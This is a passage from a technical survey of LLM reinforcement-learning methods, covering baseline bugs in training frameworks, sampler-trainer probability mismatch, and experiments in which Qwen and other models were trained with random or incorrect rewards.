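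The result applies to this version of rejection sampling, which sampled its answers once, from the untrained model. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept from the mixed set came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gains. Sampling new answers in three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Chaudhry also cites earlier work in which filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when it resampled from the current model throughout training.

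The two studies are consistent. GRPO already ignores unanimous groups, so removing the problems that produce them in advance should add little. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO's scores with and without such a filter were within 1 point of each other. The methods in *DataFlex-RL* mostly rearrange information that GRPO already uses, whereas rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and relies on an old model for the right ones.

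Chaudhry's first version of the rival method had a fault that would have exaggerated GRPO's lead. The code did not train the model on the token that ends an answer, and the share of cut-off answers on the validation problems rose to 36%. Chaudhry noticed the fault while searching for settings, corrected it and restarted all the runs.

A rival method also needs settings in which it can work. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, tested a rule that gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, so the model still learns from unanimous groups, where the answers are all correct or all wrong. With four rollouts per group, the rule reached 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% for a standard group-average method. In a logged run of the standard method, 69% of groups were unanimous. With eight rollouts per group, the scores were 85.8%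 and 81.7%, so the rule's lead shrank from 45 points to 4.

### Two bugs that weakened a baseline

The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, followed by reinforcement learning. Several 2025 papers proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage, and reported that these methods beat the standard sequence. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the fine-tuned models used for comparison.

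The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, and affected gradient accumulation. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights, and the optimizer is the code that applies the change. With a batch of 64 examples, for instance, the process works as follows:

1. The program splits the batch into four micro-batches of 16, because the GPU cannot hold all 64 examples at once.
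2. It computes a gradient for each micro-batch and adds it to a running total on the GPU.
3. To save GPU memory, some teams run the optimizer on the ordinary processor. The program then has to copy the total there before the update.
4. The faulty code made this copy only after the first micro-batch. The optimizer therefore used 16 examples, and the work on the other 48 had no effect.

The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and caused no crash or warning. It affected every framework that used this option, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since accepted a correction from Limozin and colleagues.

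The other bug was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The loss should be averaged over all answer tokens in the batch, but OpenRLHF averaged it within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 1,000 answer tokens and another has 4,000, each token should have a weight of 1/5,000. Under the faulty rule, a token in the short mini-batch has a weight of 1/2,000, four times the 1/8,000 weight of a token in the long one. The correct procedure adds up the losses and the token counts across all mini-batches and GPUs, then divides the total loss by the total number of tokens.

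Limozin and colleagues measured the effects by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug fixed separately, using three seeds.

| Fine-tuning setup | Average over six benchmarks, ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, a separate framework | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer fix added 5.1 points of accuracy, about ten standard errors. The loss fix added 0.8 points on its own (about 1.2 standard errors) and 0.6 points when combined with the optimizer fix (about 2.3 standard errors). The loss fix's effect on accuracy is therefore uncertain, although it clearly made the training loss steadier.

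The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug lowered only the baseline's scores. After the correction, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, ahead of all five mixed-policy methods compared. The best of these, SRFT, had a published average of 53.2%. Fine-tuning alone reached 52.2%, above the published scores of two of them, LUFFY (50.1%) and Prefix-RFT (51.8%). On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard sequence scored 43.7% and the best mixed-policy method 21.5%.

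The reversal did not extend to three tests outside mathematics, where SRFT still led by 62.5% to 59.9%. SRFT's own baseline was weak for another reason, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. Limozin and colleagues retrained only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and took the other three methods' Qwen scores from the original papers. They also did not test a mixed-policy stage on top of correct fine-tuning, which might still help.

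A shortened version of the standard sequence, with 50 reinforcement learning steps, averaged 55.6% and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. By the same accounting, the full 500 steps that produced the 57.0% would need roughly twice as much as LUFFY. The shortened version is therefore the better evidence that the standard sequence is more efficient.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

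A less obvious fault lies in reinforcement learning itself. Most systems produce rollouts with a fast inference engine such as vLLM (the sampler) and compute gradients with a separate trainer. Both use the same weights, but they round and order their calculations differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues showed tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

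The basic update assumes that the rollouts come from the model it is changing, a condition that researchers call on-policy. Let $p(a)$ be the trainer's probability for token $a$, $q(a)$ the sampler's, and $A(a)$ the advantage. At a given point in the text, the update should follow the left-hand sum but actually follows the right-hand one:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,A(a)\,\nabla \log p(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_a q(a)\,A(a)\,\nabla \log p(a)$$

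Here $\nabla \log p(a)$ is the change in the weights that makes token $a$ more likely. If $p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.5, the token appears in 50 of 100 samples instead of 40, so its advantage is counted too often. This makes training off-policy, even though both programs hold identical weights. Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by multiplying each term by $p(a)/q(a)$, here 0.8.

The mismatch also changes the trainer's policy in a way that has little to do with right and wrong answers. The average of $\nabla \log p(a)$ is zero over on-policy samples, so equal advantages for every token cancel out, but they don't cancel when the samples come from $q$. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the remaining term moves the trainer's policy towards the sampler's where the expected advantage is positive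 and away from it where the expected advantage is negative.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) directly tests whether this mismatch matters by comparing vLLM with VeXact, a sampler built to match the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with vLLM, rewards rose at first, but after step 280 the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 and the AIME'24 reward from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.75 and the AIME'24 reward 0.53. The large model had only one run per sampler, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO was also stable only with VeXact, across three seeds.

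The way a system computes probabilities can also hide the mismatch from its operators. The ratio that GRPO clips compares a token's current probability with its old one. Many systems recompute the old probability in the trainer, so both probabilities come from the trainer and the ratio doesn't show how the sampler differs. In the smaller model's run with recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the usual measures of how far the model had moved stayed nearly flat. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities made the problem visible but did not fix it, because the gradient was still computed from the trainer's version of the model. In the first ten steps of one such test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

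### How to measure and correct the mismatch

The basic measurement is the difference $\log p - \log q$ for each sampled token, with both probabilities computed from the same weights. In the VeXact experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the mean difference was small, but the largest in a batch could approach 1, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

Another useful number is the effective sample size, the share of samples that still contribute after weighting. The documentation of one training library, swift's *training inference mismatch*, defines it for weights $w = p/q$ as

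$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(\mathrm{E}[w])^2}{\mathrm{E}[w^2]}$$

The result is 1 if all weights are equal. If 90% of the tokens have a weight of 1 and the other 10% have a weight of 5, the result is 0.58, so the batch contains little more than half the information its size suggests.

Li and colleagues divide the difference between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities into two parts. One comes from numerical differences between the two programs and stays roughly constant during training. The other comes from lag, because the sampler keeps using old weights while the trainer updates its own. Measuring the parts separately requires one extra calculation, the trainer's probability with the sampler's weights. In their tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size for the lag fell below one half.

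Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight at a value such as 2 so that a few tokens cannot dominate an update. Other methods drop tokens or whole answers with extreme weights. Truncation is necessary because exact correction can be very noisy, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny rounding difference can make the sampler and the trainer use different subnetworks, which makes their outputs diverge sharply. One remedy, routing replay, records which subnetworks the sampler used and reuses them in the trainer.

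Yu and colleagues' own correction lowers the maximum weight as the trainer's probability rises, because the same numerical disturbance changes the weight of a high-probability token much less. It gave the highest average accuracy among the corrections they tested on three mixture-of-experts models. Without a safeguard for rounding in the stored probabilities, however, its average accuracy in one test fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

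Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the mismatch at its source by replacing BF16 with FP16, which rounds eight times more finely. This made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. It also brings the sampler's version of the model, which users run, closer to the trainer's version. Reweighting doesn't close that gap, because it only produces the right update for the trainer's version. FP16 covers a narrower range of values than BF16, so very large models may need extra protection against overflow.

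The algorithms that Qi and colleagues compared performed almost identically in FP16, so some of the differences they had measured in BF16 reflected how well each algorithm tolerated a numerical fault. A published advantage of one algorithm over another could have the same cause.

A correction that works for numerical differences can fail for lag. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, either with a sampler that used 8-bit numbers, which introduced numerical differences, or with one that kept its initial weights throughout, which introduced lag. Score centering, one of the methods in the table, subtracts the average push described above.

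| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Li and colleagues' combined method | not tested | 31.7% |
| On-policy training, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The combined method centres the numerical part, clips the lag and sends fresh weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half. In this test, it was no more accurate than the simpler combination above it, and both scored more than 14 points below on-policy training. But on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, sending fresh weights prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. The test set had only 64 puzzles, so small differences in the table mean little.

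### Why a rising reward curve is not enough

Training with faulty software often still improves a model. The models that Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned with both bugs were usable but scored about 6 points lower than they should have. The curve from a single run cannot reveal such a loss, because nobody knows how high a correct run would have scored. The 30-billion-parameter run with vLLM also looked normal until step 280.

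The reward can also rise for the wrong reason. In one control run, Chaudhry rewarded any finished answer that stated a result, correct or not. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, but accuracy with greedy decoding fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. The model had become better at stating a result but no better at working it out. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

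Scores on separate problems are therefore essential, but the evaluation program that produces them also needs checking. Before each set of runs, Liang and colleagues tested whether the program could read boxed and multiple-choice answers from a reference model. If training and evaluation use different formats, the training curves can look normal while the benchmark scores are meaningless.

### Tests that catch software faults

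Comparing token probabilities needs no training. A team samples some answers, gives the same tokens to the trainer and compares the two sets of log-probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that the sampler must report the distribution it actually drew from, including any top-p limit, and must pass on token IDs instead of text, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence. The comparison should continue during training, since the mismatch grew before every collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

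Training on a small set of solvable problems tests the whole system. Qi and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH collection from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them in training, and the pass mark was 95%. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in a second framework, Oat, before its performance declined. Truncated importance sampling reached 82% and 88%. With FP16, training accuracy reached 99%. Failing this test is strong evidence of a fault in the method or the software, but passing it does not show how well the model would perform on new problems.

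Reproducing a known result checks the parts that a team has not written itself. The easiest way to start is to score a public model. Qi and colleagues measured 29.9% for the distilled model on AIME'24, close to the 28.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had found. Reproducing a training run is harder, and so is interpreting a mismatch. Limozin and colleagues' version of LUFFY averaged 46.3%, compared with a published 50.1%. With only one seed, the gap could be due to luck, a difference in the setup or a remaining error, so it is safer to compare against the published score.

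Comparing training curves from two frameworks can expose errors that look normal in one of them, long before benchmark scores are available. Limozin and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient in OpenRLHF and verl. The optimizer bug made OpenRLHF's gradients much too small, and the loss bug made its loss erratic. After both fixes, the two frameworks' curves and final scores agreed.

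Frameworks can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl all had the loss bug. A developer can test for it without relying on another framework by taking two answers of very different lengths and computing the gradient once with both together and once in two micro-batches. The results should match up to rounding. The developer has to read the gradient where the optimizer receives it, because DeepSpeed's total on the GPU was correct and the error occurred during copying.

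## Training on random and incorrect rewards

Even with correct software and a fair baseline, a model may improve for reasons unrelated to what its reward measures. Shao and colleagues tested this by training the same model with rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer, the last of which was decided by a coin toss.

### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the questions that DeepScaleR's developers had used. Each step took 64 questions with 16 rollouts each and split the 1,024 rollouts into eight updates. A run took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. The runs differed mainly in the rule that gave a rollout 1 or 0:

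- **Correct answer.** The final answer has to match the known solution.
- **Majority vote.** The untrained model answers each question 64 times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label, right or wrong.
- **Format.** Any answer with something inside a box earns the reward.
- **Incorrect label.** The researchers kept only the questions on which the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that gave that wrong answer.
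- **Random.** Every rollout has a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contains.

They also repeated the single-question training mentioned earlier. The reported gains on MATH-500 changed between versions of the paper. Lambert, a co-author, gave the first release's figures in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025), a post on the site Interconnects. Chandak and colleagues quote a second set of figures from an early abstract.

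| Reward | First release, May 2025 | Early abstract | Preprint, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +24.6 | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +23.2 | +26.5 | +27.1 |
| One question, correct answer | +21.4 | +24.4 | +26.0 |
| Incorrect label | +21.2 | +24.6 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.8 | +21.4 | +21.4 |
| Format | +19.8 | +16.4 | +13.8 |

The revised version of February 2026 keeps the June figures for random and correct rewards, measured from the disputed baseline of 49.4%.

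Longer training probably explains part of the change. An early figure by Shao and colleagues showed accuracy after 150 steps, and the June preprint uses 300. At step 150, the model rewarded by coin toss scored 65.0% and the one rewarded for format scored 71.4%. By step 300, the first had risen to 70.8% and the second had fallen to 63.2%, so the ranking of these two rewards depends on when training stops.

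Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a rewarded one, or roughly one question per step, and the other groups contribute nothing.

Averaged over coin tosses, the advantage of every answer is zero, so a model's being often right does not explain any gain from random rewards. Such a model receives most of its rewards for right answers, but its right answers go unrewarded just as often, and GRPO then lowers their probability. Shao and colleagues make the same point about any habit common in the model's answers.

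### Other models and a newer exam

The effect was weaker or absent in most other models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards only after about 100 steps, and by just 4.9 points on the AMC questions. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

Shao and colleagues also trained four Llama 3 models and two versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Incorrect and random rewards mostly left these models' performance unchanged or made it worse. The OLMo models made large gains only when rewarded for correct answers, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved when rewarded for either correct answers or majority-vote answers.

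Models that had already been through reinforcement learning hardly responded to any reward. Two Qwen instruct models improved little even when rewarded for correct answers, which suggests that they had already gained most of what this setup could offer. If such a model also failed to improve with random rewards, that would be weak evidence about the effect of those rewards.

Two published training methods also worked well on Qwen models and often failed on the others. One trains on the test questions with majority votes as labels, and the other is the single-question method. The single-question runs may understate that method, because Shao and colleagues used the same question for all models and left out a term from the original recipe. With their setup, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.2% for the checkpoint the method's developers released.

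On AIME'24, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when trained with rewards for correct answers, 10.3 with the format reward, and 10.2 with either the incorrect or the random reward. On AIME'25, whose questions are newer than the model, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The researchers warn that differences below about 2 points on these exams may mean nothing.

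They suggest that spurious rewards bring out knowledge from pretraining, which helps less with new questions. Contamination of the older exam would produce the same pattern. AIME'25 is harder, but that alone would not explain why rewarding correct answers still helped.

### Mathematics written as Python

To explain the gains, Shao and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers. Before the reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in its solutions to 65% of the MATH-500 questions, though it could not run the code. The researchers call this code reasoning. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program and then an "output" of 10.816653826391969, which is correct to more than a dozen decimal places. It had predicted those digits one token at a time. It then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

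The model still wrote code when the numbers in a familiar question were changed, but it stopped when the question was retold as a different story. The team infers that the model had seen many worked solutions with code during pretraining.

With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose gradually to 95.6%. With the other spurious and weak rewards, it reached about 90% within 15 steps. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, the share also rose at first, but then fell. At step 150, the model trained on correct answers used code for 47% of the questions and scored 78.2%, while the model trained on coin tosses used it for 82% and scored 65.0%. Similar gains on a benchmark can therefore come from quite different changes in behaviour.

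The counts for individual questions show what happened in the random-reward run. Between the start and step 150, the number of correct answers rose from 247 to 325 out of 500:

| Way of answering before → after | Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → ordinary language | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Ordinary language → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Ordinary language → ordinary language | 33 | 15 | 31 |

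The model gave 64 of the 78 additional correct answers on questions where it switched to code. Its accuracy fell slightly on the questions it answered with code both times, so it was using code more often but not more effectively.

Counting by group probably overstates the role of code, though. The untrained model was right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without. If those two rates had stayed the same while the share of code rose to 82%, overall accuracy would have reached only 55%. The other 10 points must have come from something else, since even questions that switched away from code improved. (One table in the preprint gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

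Higher accuracy with code also doesn't prove that the code helps, because the model might write code mainly for easier questions. The researchers therefore changed the amount of code directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". The last column shows the resulting changes.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change with the Python sentence |
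|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

The sentence helped the two models that already did better with code and hurt the two that did worse with it. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 64.4%, about the same score as 150 steps of training on random rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this pattern less well. It never wrote code unprompted, but the sentence raised its score from 3.0% to 13.0%.

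Another experiment rewarded answers only for containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the prompt, while other models improved little.

The team then suppressed code by adding a condition to several rewards, so that an answer containing "python" earned nothing. With this condition, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, but its gains shrank on AMC and AIME. Rewarding correct answers still helped. OLMo2-7B-SFT does worse when it uses code, and the format and incorrect-label rewards had lowered its scores. With the condition added, they raised its scores by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

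These results show that code reasoning is a cause of the gains from the format reward, but not the only cause of the gains from incorrect labels. The same test can't determine the role of code reasoning in the gains from random rewards, because a random reward combined with a ban on code systematically discourages one kind of answer and is therefore no longer random.

Repetition is another habit that training can change. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, but often don't when they answer with code. Rewarding any answer in which no string occurs more than ten times improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but did little for other models or made them worse.

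### A better score from placeholder text

The placeholder prompt mentioned earlier, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score without any training, was "Lorem ipsum", the imitation Latin that designers use as filler. Shao and colleagues compared it with four ordinary prompts and counted how many answers the scoring program could read.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
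| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Readability explains only a small part of the gain. Assuming every unreadable answer was scored as wrong, the model's accuracy on readable answers was about 63% with the default prompt and 82% with the placeholder text. The prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues made the most answers readable but did not give the highest score.

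The researchers found that other randomly chosen texts don't always help, so the high score partly depends on the particular text they picked.

The prompt also mattered less after training. Models trained with the default prompt, "Math Problem:" and the *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompt ended with similar scores, despite starting as much as 14 points apart.

### How a wrong label can carry information

The incorrect-label reward is given for one particular wrong answer, the one the model itself gave most often. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding this answer can still help, partly because many wrong answers are close to the right one. The reasoning behind them may therefore be mostly sound, with an error near the end, and the reward strengthens the sound steps along with the error.

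The other reason is that an answer can match a label only if the program can find and read it. An unfinished or badly formatted answer gets no reward, so the incorrect-label reward partly acts as a format reward. According to the team's slides, a few of the labels treated as incorrect were variants of the correct answer that the extraction program had failed to recognise.

The team did not measure how much each of these contributed. At step 150, the format reward alone had produced a 22.0-point gain, compared with 24.2 points for incorrect labels, so readable answers may account for much of the early gain. The training questions also differed, because the incorrect-label run used only questions the model usually got wrong.

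An incorrect label is therefore a poor substitute for an uninformative reward. The coin toss is the only one of the five rewards that does not depend on the answer's content.

### Random rewards under other algorithms

If random rewards favour no answer, any change in the model must come from chance or from the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used this to test four algorithms in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, both with correct rewards and with random ones.

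Two of the algorithms are designed to follow the true gradient, the direction that increases the expected reward. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question, and does not clip or divide by the standard deviation. REBEL adjusts the model until the change in the relative probability of two answers matches the difference in their rewards. With random rewards, the true gradient is zero because every model earns the same reward on average.

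As expected, performance with RLOO and REBEL rose when rewards were correct and stayed flat when they were random. PPO and GRPO, which both clip their updates, changed performance considerably, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Training with GRPO on random rewards improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

Shao and colleagues also suspected clipping, and removed its effect from GRPO in three ways. In one set of runs, they deleted the clipping code. In two other sets, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts led to a single update, which leaves nothing to clip. Averaged over several seeds, ordinary GRPO produced a meaningful gain, but none of the three variants did. Runs with the clipping code deleted were very unstable, and some reached high scores by chance. Runs with changed batch sizes were steadier but made only an eighth as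 many updates, so less training may partly explain their flat curves.

With ordinary GRPO, Shao and colleagues report consistent gains from random rewards across seeds, while Oertell and colleagues found a gain with one seed and a loss with another. Different training settings or the small number of runs could explain the disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, also points to differences in prompts, clipping and models between the studies of random rewards. It treats the cause of the gains as an open question.

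### A random-reward run as a control

Shao and colleagues recommend random and incorrect rewards as diagnostic controls for new methods. A team would train one set of models with the proposed reward and another with rewards assigned by coin toss, keeping the starting model, questions, prompt, algorithm and number of steps the same. If both sets improve equally, the gain is no evidence that the new reward measures anything useful. If only the models trained with the proposed reward improve, the gain is unlikely to come from the algorithm itself.

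Subtracting the random-reward gain from the correct-reward gain gives a rough estimate of what the information in the reward added. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference is 29.1 − 21.4, or 7.7 points. If each gain came from one run, and runs of each recipe had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 15 points. The subtraction also assumes that correct rewards produce the random-reward gain and then add to it, which is doubtful given the difference in code use.

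Random rewards don't control for learning the answer format, because they never favour a readable answer, whereas a reward for correct answers always does. A model could stay flat with random rewards and improve with correct ones only because it had learned to box its answers. A run that rewards only the format tests for this. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2-7B is the clearest case of improvement beyond format, since rewarding correct answers helped it but format-only and random rewards didn't help much.

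Assigning rewards by a fair coin also changes the amount of training. In groups of 16, a coin almost never gives every rollout the same reward, so nearly every question contributes to the update. With correct rewards, many groups have the same reward for every rollout and contribute nothing. Scoring the rollouts correctly and then shuffling the rewards within each group would match training on correct rewards more closely, because it would preserve the weight of each question and remove only the link between reward and answer.

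The control needs as many seeds as the method it is meant to check, because its results can also vary between runs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of the model's development on synthetic arithmetic problems. They found that random rewards did little for checkpoints from pretraining, but some runs improved a great deal with checkpoints from after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data.

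In one experiment, a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from the beginning of mid-training learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
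| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The best run in the second row gained 66.5 points. The mean gain was 4.5, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. A team that did only one run would most likely have seen no effect, but could have seen a gain of 66.5 points. The gains in the last row are spread more widely, and the runs other than the best gained nearly 12 points on average.

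Because the rollouts and rewards were identical, the difference between the two checkpoints must come from the models themselves. Mao and colleagues argue that random training can enable a model to use an ability it already has but seldom applies. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

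If a model does not improve in a control run with random rewards, that result applies only to the checkpoint, task and training setup tested. A team that changes any of these needs to run the control again. OLMo2-7B did not improve with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, but a mid-training checkpoint of the same model sometimes improved on synthetic arithmetic.

Choosing the best run can also bring back information about correctness, which random rewards were meant to exclude. Someone who picks one of 32 models by its test score is using the correct answers. Mao and colleagues define a model's potential as the highest expected performance, averaged over random seeds, that a permitted training procedure can reach, but their most striking figures are for the best seed. For a control, the average over all runs is fairer, and it should be measured at a checkpoint fixed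 in advance.

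## Why a reward without information can change a model

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 in some experiments and lowered it in others, and researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, but Chen and colleagues argue that clipping has too small an effect and that a model's accuracy before training matters more. Both teams agree that, without clipping, random rewards produce an average update of zero.

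### Why the average update is zero

Without clipping, a token contributes $\rho A$ to the objective, where $\rho$ is its current probability divided by its old one and $A$ is the advantage of its rollout. Its contribution to the gradient is $A\,\nabla\rho$. A coin toss makes $A$ independent of the answer's content, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho] = 0$$

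A rollout's average advantage is zero because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and the coin has the same odds for every rollout. This holds even if the coin is biased or the advantage is divided by the standard deviation or the answer's length. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues derive the same result from the fact that a coin gives every model the same average reward.

The argument also requires that a rollout's own reward has not already influenced the weights. Shao and colleagues' setup roughly meets this condition, since each rollout is used in only one of the eight updates per batch.

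A random reward can change the model even though its effect averages to zero. If coin flips decide the rewards and eight of 16 answers are rewarded, those eight get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so the update makes the eight more likely regardless of their content. Each new batch rewards another arbitrary selection, so the weights follow a random walk, and a single run can end well above or below its starting accuracy.

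The zero gradient rules out a steady push on the weights, but the average accuracy over many runs can still change because the effects of opposite steps need not cancel. If a step in one direction adds 10 points and the reverse step removes 4, the two average to a gain of 3.

### What clipping removes

Clipping upsets this balance by removing upward pushes on tokens above the upper limit and downward pushes on tokens below the lower one. Shao and colleagues worked out what remains in each case:

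| Current ratio | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if it is negative | Average under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Upward | None | $+\mu\,\nabla\rho$ |
| Between the limits | Upward | Downward | 0 |
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | None | Downward | $-\mu\,\nabla\rho$ |

Here $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of such an advantage. It is about 0.48 for groups of 16 with rewards set by a fair coin. The last column is the clipping bias, the part of the average gradient caused by clipping. It pulls a token's probability back towards its old value, whether the probability has risen or fallen.

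Shao and colleagues argue that this pull affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$. No probability can exceed 1, so only the token's floor of 0.68 has any effect, and any bias from its own ratio is upward. A token that had a probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024 and a floor of 0.016. Once it rises past 0.024, rewards stop raising it, but penalties still lower it.

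The unlikely token also reaches its limits after a smaller change in its score. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay fixed, the token at 0.02 reaches its ceiling when its score rises by 0.19, while the token at 0.85 reaches its floor only when its score falls by 0.98. When an unlikely token's score falls, the other tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of it goes to the likely ones.

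DAPO had already described a similar effect with correct rewards. A passage from it quoted on Interconnects explains that the upper limit makes it hard to raise the probability of an unlikely token. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

However, the example of the 0.85 token leaves out the tokens it competes with. Suppose there are only two options, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. If the likely option rises to 0.88, the unlikely one falls to its floor of 0.12, and beyond that point the bias pushes the likely option back down. If the likely option falls to 0.82, the unlikely one reaches its ceiling of 0.18, and the bias then pushes the likely option back up.

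The two effects differ in strength. The difference between the scores must change by 0.22 to reach a probability of 0.82, and by 0.26 to reach 0.88. The push at 0.82 is about 40% stronger, because the same gradient step moves probabilities more when the options are closer to even. The net bias still favours the likely option, but less than the one-token example suggests.

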